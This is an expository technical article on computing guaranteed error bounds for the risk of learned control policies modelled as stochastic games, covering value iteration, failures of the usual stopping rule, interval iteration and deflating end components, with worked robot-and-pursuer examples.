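# Guaranteed error bounds in verifying learned policies against adversaries

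## Stochastic games and the probability of reaching an unsafe state

A learned policy is a rule for choosing actions that a program acquires through training, usually by trial and error (reinforcement learning) and usually in the form of a neural network. Because the rule isn't written out, people can't read it to find out what a machine will do in a situation that training never produced. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes the lack of rigorous guarantees for such policies as a major barrier to their deployment in safety-critical work. One response is to model the machine, its surroundings and an opponent who wants it to fail as a stochastic game, and then compute the probability of failure when the opponent plays as well as possible. Lloyd Shapley defined stochastic games in 1953 (Attia and Oliu-Barton, *A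 formula for the value of a stochastic game*). *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024) dates the first software tools for checking them to a little over ten years before its publication.

### A robot, a pursuer and a slippery floor

For example, a robot on a five-by-five grid might have to reach a charging dock while a second machine, under hostile control, tries to ram it. The two take turns moving. The floor is slippery, so when the robot is commanded to move one cell north, it may do so, stay where it is or slide too far. A neural network trained in simulation picks the robot's moves.

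A *state* of this game records everything that affects what can happen next: the robot's cell, the pursuer's cell and whose turn it is. There are 25 × 25 × 2 = 1,250 states. An *action* is a command available to the player whose turn it is. A *transition probability* is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, and it does not depend on anything that happened earlier. A state is *unsafe* if the robot and the pursuer share a cell. *Risk* is the probability of reaching an unsafe state, with no limit on the number of moves.

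Real models are much larger. One grid benchmark that Andriushchenko and colleagues used has 106,524 states when both grid parameters are 10, and 1,436,404 when both are 20. The last stage of the chase is small enough to calculate by hand. The robot stands close to the dock with a pillar between it and the pursuer, and only four states matter: R (the robot moves), P (the pursuer moves), and caught and docked, which both end the game.

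| State | Action | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| R | dash | docked with probability 0.7, caught with 0.3 |
| R | dodge | P, with certainty |
| P | lunge | caught with probability 0.1, docked with 0.4, back to R with 0.5 |
| P | wait | back to R, with certainty |

Dashing is risky for the robot, whereas dodging around the pillar always works but brings it no closer to the dock. If the adversary lunges, it can miss so badly that the robot reaches the dock unopposed.

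### Policies, Markov chains and games

A *policy* is a rule that chooses a player's action, possibly at random, based on the current state or the whole history of play. A policy that depends only on the current state is *memoryless*. Some papers use the term "strategy" or "scheduler" instead of "policy".

Suppose the trained network dodges with probability 0.99 and dashes otherwise, and the pursuer always lunges. With both strategies fixed, the game becomes a *Markov chain*, in which chance alone picks the next state. From R, this chain moves to P with probability 0.99, to docked with 0.007 and to caught with 0.003. If x is the risk from R, then x = 0.003 + 0.99 × (0.1 + 0.5x), which gives x ≈ 0.202. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) builds its chain the same way, multiplying the policy's action probabilities by the model's transition probabilities,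 and then passes the chain to Storm, a program that computes reachability probabilities.

With the network fixed, only the pursuer still has choices to make, so the model is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). The pursuer's best plan is to keep waiting while the robot dodges, until the network eventually dashes and runs the full risk of 0.3. The network's worst-case risk is therefore 0.3, even though it dashes only once in a hundred turns. Testing against lunging opponents would give a risk of 0.202, which is correct for those opponents but about a third below the worst case. This is the main reason to compute the risk over all adversaries instead of sampling a few.

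If both players are free to choose their actions, the model is a *turn-based stochastic game*. *Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (Kelmendi, Krämer and colleagues, 2018) defines this as a finite set of states divided between the two players, a non-empty set of actions for each state, and a probability distribution over next states for each action. In a *concurrent* game, both players choose at the same time. Andriushchenko and colleagues consider concurrent games more realistic for simultaneous decisions, but they take more computation to solve.

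### The value, and who chooses first

The *controller* is the player whose behaviour is to be made safe, and it minimises the risk. The *adversary* maximises it. Write π for a controller policy, σ for an adversary policy and F for the set of unsafe states. The *value* of a state s is the risk when both play as well as they can:

$$V(s)=\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\sigma}\;\Pr\nolimits_s^{\pi,\sigma}(\text{reach }F)$$

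Read literally, the formula makes the controller commit first, and the adversary replies with full knowledge of the policy. That looks like a handicap. In the four-state game one can check whether it is, because each player has just two policies that are memoryless and do not randomise. These are the risks from R:

| | Adversary always lunges | Adversary always waits | Worst case for the controller |
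|---|---|---|---|
| Controller always dashes | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Controller always dodges | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The entry 0.2 solves x = 0.1 + 0.5x, and the entry 0 is the case where the two machines circle a pillar forever. If the controller commits first, it picks dodging, and the probability of reaching an unsafe state is 0.2. If the adversary commits first, it picks lunging, because if it waited, the controller could dodge with no risk. The probability is again 0.2, so neither player gains by knowing the other's policy in advance.

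The same holds in every turn-based game of this kind. *Qualitative Reachability in Stochastic BPA Games* (Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues, 2010) derives the equality of min-max and max-min from a theorem of Donald Martin that also covers games with infinitely many states, where the value exists but an optimal policy may not. In finite games both players have optimal policies, and Kelmendi and colleagues note that memoryless ones suffice. A more elementary argument works for finite games, but it needs the equations used to compute the value.

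### The Bellman equations and their least solution

The value of a state depends on the values of its successors. If δ(s,a,s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, then

$$V(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is unsafe}\\ 0 & \text{if no path leads from } s \text{ to an unsafe state}\\ \min_a \sum_{s'}\delta(s,a,s')\,V(s') & \text{if the controller moves in } s\\ \max_a \sum_{s'}\delta(s,a,s')\,V(s') & \text{if the adversary moves in } s\end{cases}$$

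These are the *Bellman equations*. For the chase they shrink to two lines:

$$V(R)=\min\{0.3,\;V(P)\},\qquad V(P)=\max\{0.1+0.5\,V(R),\;V(R)\}$$

The equations hold whenever both unknowns equal the same number from 0.2 to 0.3. The extra solutions come from the loop of dodging and waiting. If R had risk 0.3, then waiting in P would be worth 0.3 to the adversary, and if P had risk 0.3, then dodging would be no better for the robot than dashing. Each 0.3 follows from the other, although no actual collision accounts for the excess over 0.2. Kelmendi and colleagues give an even smaller case, an MDP in which two states have value 0.5 but setting both to 1 also solves the equations.

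The true value is the *least* solution. Shapley's original results concern games that discount the future, which is equivalent to a fixed chance of play stopping at each move. Discounting rules out extra solutions because no loop can sustain a value forever. A reachability probability has no discount, so a loop like the one round the pillar can sustain a value forever and allow extra solutions.

### Three rounds of value iteration

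*Value iteration* computes the least solution by starting too low and working upwards. It starts with the number 1 for every unsafe state and 0 for every other state, then repeatedly recomputes each state's number from its successors' numbers in the previous round. Each such recomputation is called a *Bellman update*. In the chase, the caught state stays at 1 and the docked state stays at 0.

| Round | R: the smaller of dash and dodge | P: the larger of lunge and wait |
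|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | min(0.3, 0) = 0 | max(0.1 + 0.5 × 0, 0) = 0.1 |
| 2 | min(0.3, 0.1) = 0.1 | max(0.1 + 0.5 × 0, 0) = 0.1 |
| 3 | min(0.3, 0.1) = 0.1 | max(0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1, 0.1) = 0.15 |

The numbers after round n, written Lₙ, are the values of a shorter game in which the adversary must cause the collision within n moves, counting both players' moves. The number for R is 0 in round 1 because the robot can prevent a collision in one move by dodging. More moves can only help the adversary, so the numbers never fall, and they never exceed the true value. In this game they never reach it either. The number for P continues 0.15, 0.175, 0.175 and so on, and its distance from 0.2 halves every second round.

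The numbers Lₙ converge to a limit V, which is also a solution of the equations. For any n, the adversary can guarantee a risk of at least Lₙ by planning n moves ahead, even if it has to announce the plan. So an adversary that commits first can guarantee a risk as close to V as it likes.

The controller can keep the risk at or below V even when it commits first, by taking an action in each state that attains the minimum in the Bellman equation. The value of V at the current state then stays the same on average after a move from one of the controller's states, and stays the same or falls on average after a move from one of the adversary's. Since V is 1 at unsafe states and never negative, the probability of a collision by any given move is at most the average of V at that move, which is at most V at the start. The result is therefore V whichever player commits first.

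The controller's half of the argument holds for any solution with values between 0 and 1, not just for V, the limit of the rounds. Every such solution is therefore at or above the true risk, and V is the smallest of them.

The adversary cannot choose an optimal strategy as simply. At the true values, lunging from P and waiting both score 0.2, since lunging gives 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2. A pursuer that breaks the tie by always waiting never catches a robot that always dodges.

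Exact methods include strategy iteration, which repeatedly evaluates and improves a policy. However, *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (Azeem, Křetínský and Weininger, 2024) reports that the leading model checkers, PRISM and Storm, use value iteration by default because it handles large models better. Kelmendi and colleagues wrote in 2018 that nobody knew a polynomial-time algorithm for these games. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a set of results from an unreleased OpenAI model, includes quasipolynomial algorithms for them, whose running time grows somewhat faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential.

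### Maximizer is the adversary

Much of the literature treats reaching the target as success. Kelmendi and colleagues, like Azeem and colleagues, call the player who wants to reach it Maximizer and the other player Minimizer. When the target is the unsafe set, Maximizer is the adversary and Minimizer is the controller, and every theorem still holds. In *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (2025), the reachability player is likewise the adversary and the safety player is the controller.

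Papers on shields often use the opposite convention. A *shield* is a component that blocks or replaces a policy's actions at run time to keep risk low. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the maximising side tries to satisfy the safety property and the minimising side acts adversarially. If the property is to stay out of the unsafe set forever, the result is the probability of staying safe, which for the chase would be 0.8 instead of a risk of 0.2. Subtracting from 1 converts between the two, but it also turns an upper bound on risk into a lower bound on the probability of safety. A reader who confuses the conventions can therefore mistake an optimistic number for a cautious one.

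### What a reported risk of 0.001 establishes

Suppose a tool analyses the full grid game and prints a risk of 0.001. What has it established?

If the number comes from value iteration, it approaches the true risk from below, so, rounding errors aside, it shows that the adversary can achieve a risk of *at least* 0.001. A safety case needs an upper bound. Tools usually stop when two successive rounds differ by less than a chosen tolerance, but that difference does not bound the remaining error. In the chase, a tolerance of 0.06 would end the computation after round 3 and give 0.1 for R, half the true risk.

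*Interval iteration* computes a falling upper bound U alongside the rising lower bound L and stops when the two are close. The true value lies between them, so the error is at most the *precision gap* U − L. The upper bound needs extra care wherever play can cycle forever. In the chase, for example, ordinary updates from above would get stuck at 0.3, which is the greatest solution of the equations.

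Andriushchenko and colleagues divide their measurements of game solvers into results with no strict guarantee of correctness and results that lie within one millionth of the true value. A reported 0.001 from the second group means that the risk in the model is between 0.000999 and 0.001001. This is the risk for the best possible controller, unless someone fixed the trained network's policy before the computation began. For the network that dodges 99 times in 100, the value of the game is 0.2, but the network's own worst-case risk is 0.3.

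## Counterexamples to the usual stopping rule

In the chase, the usual stopping rule gave half the true risk, but it can do far worse. *Reachability in MDPs* (Haddad and Monmege, 2014) presents a small Markov chain with a true risk of 1/2, on which the rule can stop at a number arbitrarily close to 0. The chain involves no choices, so the error does not depend on how one models an adversary. A Markov chain is also an MDP and a stochastic game with a single action in each state, so the counterexample applies to those models too.

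### A chain with a risk of one half

The chain has 2n + 1 states, numbered 0 to 2n. Play starts at the middle state, n, and ends at state 0, a crash, or state 2n, a dock. From n, play moves one state left or right with probability 1/2 each. From any other nonterminal state, it moves one state further from n or jumps back to n, again with probability 1/2 each. This is like a machine that crashes only after n failures in a row, finishes its job only after n successes in a row, and otherwise starts again.

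The true risk from n is 1/2 by symmetry. Counting attempts gives the same result, where an attempt starts at n and lasts until play reaches an end or jumps back to n. An attempt ends in a crash with probability 1/2ⁿ, since all n moves must go the same way, and at the dock with the same probability. Every other attempt returns to n. Play eventually reaches one of the two ends, and both are equally likely, so the risk is 1/2.

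Value iteration begins with 1 for the crash and 0 for everything else:

| Round | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State n | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/8 |
| … | | | | | | |
| n | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2ⁿ | 1/2ⁿ |

In each of these rounds, exactly one state gets a new number, which is half that of its left neighbour. The states nearer the crash do not change, because the other half of their average comes from state n, which stays at 0 until round n. State n then gets the probability of a crash within n moves, and only one path is that short. The changes therefore shrink from round to round, although the computation has covered only one of the hundreds or thousands of attempts that play will typically need. If the tolerance is 1/2ⁿ,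 the rule stops the computation at this point and gives 1/2ⁿ as the risk.

No fixed tolerance is small enough for every chain. A tolerance of one millionth fails at n = 20, because 1/2²⁰ is about 0.00000095. The error can also exceed 1/2. If n = 10 and the dock's side of the chain has ten more states, docking becomes 1,024 times rarer than crashing and the true risk rises to 0.999, but the first ten rounds give the same results as before.

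### What the tools printed

*Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs* (Haddad and Monmege, 2016) reports a test of the chain in PRISM, with n = 10 and a tolerance of 0.001. PRISM offers two versions of the usual rule. The absolute version compares the largest change with the tolerance, while the relative version first divides each state's change by its new value. The absolute rule stopped after 10 steps with a risk of 0.000977 (1/1,024), and the relative rule stopped after 780 steps with a risk of 0.198. PRISM reported convergence both times, without a warning.

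The relative rule runs longer because early changes are as large as the numbers themselves, but it eventually fails for a similar reason. Around round 780, the middle state's number is 0.198 and rises by roughly 0.0002 per round, a relative change of about a thousandth, but it still has to rise by another 0.302. Play on this chain lasts 1,534 moves on average (3 × 2⁹ − 2), so each round closes only about 1/1,534 of the remaining distance. The error is therefore about 1,530 times the last change, and neither version of the rule accounts for this factor.

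Haddad and Monmege's own prototype of interval iteration needed 10,548 steps on the same chain and returned a lower bound of 0.4995 and an upper bound of 0.5005. Here the bounds have a simple meaning. L is the probability that play has crashed by the given round, and U is the probability that it has not yet docked. The precision gap is the probability that neither has happened. Because of the symmetry, one can work out what the gap was when PRISM stopped:

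| Rule | Rounds | Lower bound | Upper bound | Precision gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 10 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Relative | 780 | 0.198 | 0.802 | 0.604 |
| Interval iteration | 10,548 | 0.4995 | 0.5005 | 0.001 |

PRISM did not compute the upper bounds in the first two rows. If it had, the user would have seen that the true value was still almost entirely undetermined after ten rounds. When the final gap between the bounds is 0.001, their midpoint is off by at most 0.0005. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) therefore lets interval iteration stop once the gap is below twice the tolerance.

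*Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker* (Baier, Klein and colleagues, 2017) reports results from three model checkers on a 41-state version of the chain (n = 20), where the correct answer is 0.5. MRMC returned 0, PRISM returned about 0.1943, and IscasMC also failed. PRISM's result is what one would expect from the relative rule with a tolerance of one millionth, which would stop on this chain at about 0.194 after some 770,000 rounds. Even a long computation can therefore end far from the correct answer. MRMC's answer of 0 is the middle state's value throughout the first 19 rounds.

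Baier and colleagues also adapted the chain to expected costs. In their version, the true expected total is 1 from every state except the last, but the rule stops while the computed values for those states are all more than 3/8 too low. They found inaccurate results on standard benchmarks as well, so the problem is not limited to artificial examples.

*Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023) calls it surprising that, until a few years earlier, nobody knew a stopping criterion for reachability that came with a guarantee. Model checkers are meant to give guarantees, yet all of them relied on a best-effort approach. Two groups then independently thought of computing upper bounds as well.

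### Why a smaller tolerance is not a repair

On the chain with n = 10, the absolute rule would need a tolerance of about 0.00000065 to come within 0.001 of the true value. Adding one state to each side halves that tolerance. A suitable tolerance always exists, but finding it requires knowing how slowly the particular model converges.

A 2019 tool competition required answers within 0.1% of the true value, and the teams knew the benchmarks and their results in advance. Every team could therefore have picked, for each model, the loosest tolerance that still gave an acceptable answer, which no user with a new model can do. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues report in *On Correctness, Precision, and Performance in Quantitative Verification* that the participants settled on a tolerance of one millionth, PRISM's default, and concede that this penalised slower tools for producing correct results.

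Even a tolerance of zero can fail. For n = 1,100, 1/2¹¹⁰⁰ is too small for double-precision arithmetic, which rounds it to 0, so the numbers stop changing after 1,074 rounds with the middle state still at 0. Interval iteration would also get stuck on this chain, but with a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1, so it would run forever without reporting a wrong answer. Something similar happened in the 2020 competition, where one tool ran value iteration until its numbers stopped changing. On several models with cycles, it terminated although the exact numbers would have kept changing, which Budde and colleagues attributed to rounding.

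Another solution is to fix the number of rounds beforehand. Haddad and Monmege prove a bound on how many rounds suffice, based on the smallest transition probability and on how many moves play may need to end. The bound is safe, but it has to cover the worst model with those two parameters. For n = 10 and a gap of 0.001, their formula gives about 70,700 rounds, nearly seven times as many as interval iteration took. For n = 20, it gives about 145 million.

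### Which way the error points

Value iteration approaches the true probability from below, so stopping early gives an underestimate. If the target is the unsafe set, this understates the risk, and an engineer could approve an unsafe controller. If the target is a goal to be reached safely, it understates the chance of success. An engineer might then reject a good controller or spend money improving it, but would not approve a bad one because of the underestimate.

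In the chain, play ends at one of the two ends with probability 1, so the probability of never crashing equals the probability of docking, and both are 1/2. Suppose one engineer uses the tool to find the probability of never crashing. The tool computes the probability of crashing, stops after ten rounds at 0.000977, and subtracts this from 1 to give 0.999. If a colleague uses it to find the probability of docking, the tool again stops after ten rounds, by symmetry, and gives 0.001. Both engineers use the same model and tolerance, and both see a message that the iteration converged.

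The usual rule is enough to prove a lower bound on the probability of reaching a goal. If value iteration has reached 0.9 for the probability of docking, then, rounding aside, the true probability is at least 0.9, no matter why the computation stopped. The rule gives no such guarantee for a claim that the risk is at most 0.1. A shield that relies on such a risk estimate inherits its error, as can happen with this chain.

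The risk is at most 1 minus the probability of docking, so a lower bound on that probability gives an upper bound on the risk. On the chain, this upper bound is the same as the one from interval iteration. The method works less well where play can go on forever. In the chase, the robot can guarantee docking only with probability 0.7, by dashing at once, because the pursuer can prevent it from docking any other way. The resulting upper bound on the risk is 0.3, while the true value is 0.2. The bound is too high because it counts an endless chase round the pillar as a failure, although such a chase does no harm.

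### Discounted values have an error bound

These counterexamples may surprise readers from reinforcement learning, where the usual stopping rule has a sound justification. Reinforcement learning commonly uses *discounted* values, which are multiplied by a factor g, somewhat below 1, for each move into the future, so an event after T moves is weighted by gᵀ.

Suppose two assignments of numbers to states differ by at most d in every state. After one discounted Bellman update they differ by at most g·d. Taking averages, minima and maxima cannot widen a difference, and the factor g shrinks it. Now let the two assignments be the results of the last two rounds. If the last round changed no number by more than d, the next would change none by more than g·d, the one after that by more than g²·d, and so on. Everything still to come therefore adds up to at most

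$$g\,d+g^2d+g^3d+\dots=\frac{g}{1-g}\,d$$

With a discount factor g = 0.99, the factor g/(1−g) is 99, so a change of 0.000001 in the last iteration leaves an error of at most 0.000099. This guarantee holds for every model, with or without an adversary, and requires no upper bound. Baier and colleagues mention that discounting can give a safe stopping criterion, but add that it "makes little sense" for reachability probabilities.

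The trouble is that the bound concerns a different quantity. Since play in effect stops with probability 1−g before every move, the discounted risk is the probability of a crash before that happens. With g = 0.99 play lasts 100 moves on average. The chain with n = 10 needs 1,534, so most of its crashes come too late to count for much. One can push g closer to 1, but then the error bound gets worse:

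| Discount factor | Average moves before play stops | Discounted risk on the chain | Error bound for a last change of 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.028 | 0.000099 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.196 | 0.000999 |
| 0.99999 | 100,000 | 0.492 | 0.099999 |
| 1 | no limit | 0.5 | none |

A verifier who used g = 0.99 would get a precise answer, 0.028, with a valid guarantee, but would understate the risk by a factor of almost 18.

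Discounting can also change which adversary looks most dangerous. Without a discount, the pursuer's best plan against the trained network in the chase is to wait, which gives a risk of 0.3. With g = 0.99 per move, waiting scores only 0.100, because the network's rare dash tends to come late, while always lunging scores 0.194. The discounted analysis would therefore give 0.194 as the worst case and lunging as the most dangerous attack. This is a serious distortion for a safety claim, because a collision after 200 moves counts as much as an early one.

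### Undiscounted bounds in control theory

Control engineers often want the total undiscounted cost of steering a system to a target, which raises the same difficulty because the factor g/(1−g) is infinite at g = 1. In *Value iteration with stopping criterion* (June 2026), Granzotto, Postoyan and colleagues proved error bounds that stay finite there. Their stopping rule still uses the difference between successive rounds, but the tolerance may vary with the state, the discount factor and the number of rounds.

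This is possible under two assumptions about the system. First, every move made while the system is away from the target must have a cost, which increases with the distance. Second, the system must be able to reach the target at a total cost that is small when it starts nearby. If the last round adds little to the cost, the system must then be close to the target, so the remaining cost is small. In one worked example, the best total cost is at most 14 times the distance from the target, on a suitable measure of distance. Without discounting, a tolerance of 0.001 then guarantees an error of at most 0.014.

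A risk does not satisfy these assumptions, because moves add nothing to the total until the collision itself, and circling a pillar adds nothing however long it lasts. A small last change therefore need not mean that play is nearly over. When the absolute rule stopped on the chain after ten rounds, play was still going on with probability 0.998. Granzotto and colleagues also assume that each round's computation is exact, and they restrict their results to deterministic systems, leaving stochastic ones to future work. For an undiscounted risk in a model with chance, the last change alone gives no usable bound, so a tool has to get its upper bound another way.

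## Proofs for turn-based games

Interval iteration gets its upper bound by also running value iteration from above. It keeps a lower bound L(s) and an upper bound U(s) for every state s. L starts as in ordinary value iteration. U starts at 0 for states from which no path leads to an unsafe state, which a simple graph search can find, and at 1 for all other states. Every round applies the same Bellman update to both bounds, and the computation stops once U − L at the starting state is below the tolerance.

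U can never fall below the value V, because raising a successor's number cannot lower an average, a minimum or a maximum. So if U is at least V everywhere before an update, the updated U is at least the updated V, which is the same as V. Since L never exceeds V, the true risk lies between the bounds after every round. A verifier who only has to show that a risk is below 0.01 can stop as soon as U at the start state drops below 0.01, however wide the gap between U and L still is.

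Like L, U is the value of a shorter game. After n rounds, U is the risk if the adversary wins whenever play has not reached safety within n moves. An undecided game counts as a win for the controller in L and for the adversary in U. The difference between U and L shrinks toward zero as n grows if play is bound to end, but it may not if the adversary can keep play undecided forever.

### Where the upper bound gets stuck

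An *end component* is a set of states in which the players can choose to stay forever. More exactly, it is a non-empty set T of states together with some of the actions available in them. None of these actions can lead out of T, and every state of T can be reached from every other using only these actions.

Kelmendi and colleagues illustrate the problem with an MDP with two states, s and t, in which only the adversary chooses. The only action from s leads to t. From t, the adversary can go back to s or strike. A strike leads to a collision, to a safe end or back to t, with probability 1/3 each. If the adversary keeps striking, the risk x of a collision from t satisfies x = 1/3 + x/3, so x = 1/2.

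Ordinary updates from above never get there, because they compute

$$U(s)=U(t),\qquad U(t)=\max\{U(s),\;\tfrac13+\tfrac13U(t)\}$$

with the previous round's numbers on the right. Both states start at 1. Striking now scores only 2/3, but going back to s scores 1, because s still has the number 1, and s keeps that number because t has it. L climbs towards 1/2 while U stays at 1 forever. The upper bound is true, but it says nothing, and the loop never ends.

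### Collapsing end components in an MDP

For MDPs, Haddad and Monmege remove the end components before iterating. If only the adversary chooses, all states in an end component have the same risk, because the adversary can move from any of them to any other and leave by the exit that is best for it. One can therefore merge them into a single state that keeps only the actions that may lead out. A component with no such action becomes part of the safe end. If only the controller chooses, it can stay in the component forever, so the risk there is 0 and the whole component joins the safe end.

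Once s and t are a single state, only the strike remains, and the bounds close in on 1/2:

| Round | L | U | Precision gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 4/9 | 5/9 | 1/9 |
| 3 | 13/27 | 14/27 | 1/27 |

After collapsing, play ends with probability 1 under every policy. The Bellman equations then have only one solution, and both bounds converge to it.

Haddad and Monmege also bound the number of rounds. They sort the states into layers, with the end states in layer 0. Each higher layer holds the remaining states whose actions all have some chance of leading to a lower layer. If I is the number of the highest layer and η is the smallest positive transition probability, then play from any state, under any policy, ends within I moves with probability at least η^I. The probability that play has not ended after kI moves is therefore at most (1 − η^I)^k.

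The precision gap is no larger than that. Let the adversary use the policy that attains U, so that U is the probability of a collision within kI moves plus the probability of no decision by then. The first part is at most L, because L is the highest such probability over all policies. What remains of U is the probability of no decision. For a tolerance ε, interval iteration therefore stops after at most

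$$I\cdot\left\lceil\frac{\log\varepsilon}{\log(1-\eta^{I})}\right\rceil$$

rounds. In the merged example, I = 1 and η = 1/3, so a tolerance of 0.001 needs at most 18 rounds. It actually takes 7. The bound deteriorates quickly with depth, because η^I shrinks exponentially. This is the formula that greatly overestimated the number of rounds for the 21-state chain.

The number of rounds needed to close the gap also depends on where one measures it. Haddad and Monmege describe a chain on which the gap at the starting state closes after n − 1 rounds, but closing it at every state takes a number of rounds proportional to n².

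### Why one cannot collapse a game

In a game, two states of the same end component can have different values. The following example adds numbers to a three-state game from Kelmendi and colleagues. A robot in state p hides behind one of two pillars, q or r. The pursuer then either strikes, which ends the game, or waits, in which case the robot has to choose again.

| State | Who moves | Choices | Value |
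|---|---|---|---|
| p | controller | go to q, or go to r | 0.2 |
| q | adversary | strike with risk 0.2, or wait (back to p) | 0.2 |
| r | adversary | strike with risk 0.6, or wait (back to p) | 0.6 |

The robot always chooses q, and the pursuer gains nothing by waiting. The three states form an end component, and ordinary updates to the upper bound leave all of them at 1.

Collapsing would merge the three into one state with both strikes available. The adversary would pick the better one, so p and q would get a risk of 0.6, three times the true value. The lower bound would also converge to 0.6, so interval iteration would report a narrow interval that does not contain the true risk, which is worse than reporting 1. In an MDP the adversary could move from q to r, but here the controller decides at p and never lets it reach r.

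Merging only p and q and deleting the robot's move to r would be correct, but requires knowing that q is the better pillar. One round of updates is enough to show that here, but in a larger game the two risks may come from computations that converge only in the limit. If the risks are equal, the bounds may never show whether one pillar is better or the choice makes no difference. Kelmendi and colleagues note that collapsing extends to games in which each end component belongs to one player. Where both players have states in a component, they needed a method that leaves the game unchanged.

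### Best exits

Play that stays in an end component forever never causes a collision, so long as the component contains no unsafe state. To win, the adversary must at some point take an action that can lead out. Its *best exit* from T is the highest value of any such action:

$$\mathrm{exit}_{V}(T)=\max_{\substack{s\in T,\ \text{adversary moves in } s\\ a\ \text{can lead out of}\ T}}\ \sum_{s'}\delta(s,a,s')\,V(s')$$

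The controller's best exit is the *lowest* value among its own actions that can leave T. By convention, the best exit is 0 for an adversary with no exit and 1 for a controller with no exit.

An end component is *bloated* if the controller's best exit is higher than the adversary's. The controller then prefers to stay. The adversary ought to leave, but as long as the numbers inside the component are too high, staying scores at least as well. A component is *simple* if every state in it has a value equal to the adversary's best exit, which means that the controller cannot keep the adversary away from that exit. The pillar game has three end components:

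| End component | Adversary's best exit | Controller's best exit | Bloated? | Simple? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {p, q} | 0.2 | 0.6 | yes | yes |
| {p, r} | 0.6 | 0.2 | no | no |
| {p, q, r} | 0.6 | none, so 1 | yes | no |

Bloated components are exactly what stops the upper bound from converging. For every number m between the values of the two best exits, the Bellman equations have a solution whose lowest value in the component is m. In the pillar game, p can take any value from 0.2 to 1, and updating from above gives the largest. The 2018 paper made the stronger claim that some solution equals m throughout the component. In the 2022 journal version, Kelmendi and colleagues give a counterexample to that claim and prove the weaker one, which is enough.

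Conversely, if a game has no bloated components apart from its end states, ordinary updates from above converge to the value. Suppose the robot in p also had an escape route with a risk of 0.1. The loops would remain, but the controller too would now choose to leave. U(p) would fall to 0.1 in the first round, and U(q) and U(r) would fall to 0.2 and 0.6 in the second.

The same distinction explains the chase round the pillar, where states R and P form an end component. The adversary's best exit is to lunge, worth 0.2, and the controller's is to dash, worth 0.3. The component is bloated, and ordinary updates from above stop at 0.3 because that is the value of dashing.

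### Deflating, round by round

Kelmendi and colleagues fix this by *deflating* U, which means lowering it throughout an end component to the value of the adversary's best exit, computed from the current U. Deflating {p, q, r} would lower U to 0.6 at all three states. This bound is correct but too loose for p and q, so the algorithm has to find the simple component {p, q} inside {p, q, r}.

Simple components depend on the values, which nobody knows yet, so the algorithm guesses them from L. In each controller state, it sets aside every action except those with the lowest L. It then takes the maximal end components of what is left, meaning those that no larger one contains. In outline:

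```
L(s) = 1 if s is unsafe, otherwise 0
U(s) = 0 if no path leads from s to an unsafe state, otherwise 1

repeat
    apply one Bellman update to L and one to U
    in each controller state, keep only the actions with the lowest L
    for each maximal end component T of the remaining game
            that contains no unsafe state:
        m = highest U of any adversary action that can lead out of T
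            (0 if there is none)
        for each s in T:  U(s) = min(U(s), m)
until U(start) - L(start) < tolerance
```

The actions set aside return in the next round, so a wrong guess has no lasting effect on the game. On the pillar game, the algorithm needs two rounds:

| Round | Step | L at p, q, r | U at p, q, r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1 | Bellman update | 0, 0.2, 0.6 | 1, 1, 1 |
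| 1 | deflate {p, q} | 0, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.2, 1 |
| 2 | Bellman update | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |

After the first Bellman update, L is 0.2 at q and 0.6 at r, so the robot's only remaining move in p is to q. The states p and q then form the only end component apart from the end states. The adversary can leave it only by striking from q, so the upper bounds of p and q drop to 0.2. State r needs no deflating. In round 2, waiting in r leads to a state with upper bound 0.2, so the strike with risk 0.6 determines U(r).

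The chase takes longer, because a lunge can lead back to R, and the value of the exit therefore depends on the component itself. These are the numbers for R:

| Round | L | U without deflating | U with deflating | Precision gap with deflating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.225 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2125 | 0.1125 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.2063 | 0.0563 |
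| 16 | 0.1992 | 0.3 | 0.2000 | 0.0008 |

In the first round, for example, the dash lowers U(R) to 0.3. The lunge then scores 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25, and deflating lowers U to 0.25 in both states. From then on, the distance between U and 0.2 halves every round, while the distance between L and 0.2 halves only every second round. With a tolerance of 0.001, the algorithm stops after round 16. The usual rule with a tolerance of 0.06 gave 0.1 after round 3, when the upper bound on the risk would still have been 0.2125.

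### Why deflating never lowers U too far

In an end component T without unsafe states, every controller state has an action that stays in T. The controller can therefore use only such actions until the adversary takes an action that can lead out of T, and then switch to its optimal policy. If the adversary never takes such an action, no collision occurs. If it does, the risk from then on is at most the value of that action, which is at most the value of the adversary's best exit. So no state in T has a value above that of the best exit.

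The algorithm computes the best exit from U instead of V, which can only raise the exit's value. A wrong guess about which components are simple is therefore harmless. If the algorithm deflated {p, r} in some early round, it would lower the bounds to no less than 0.6, which is a loose but valid bound for p.

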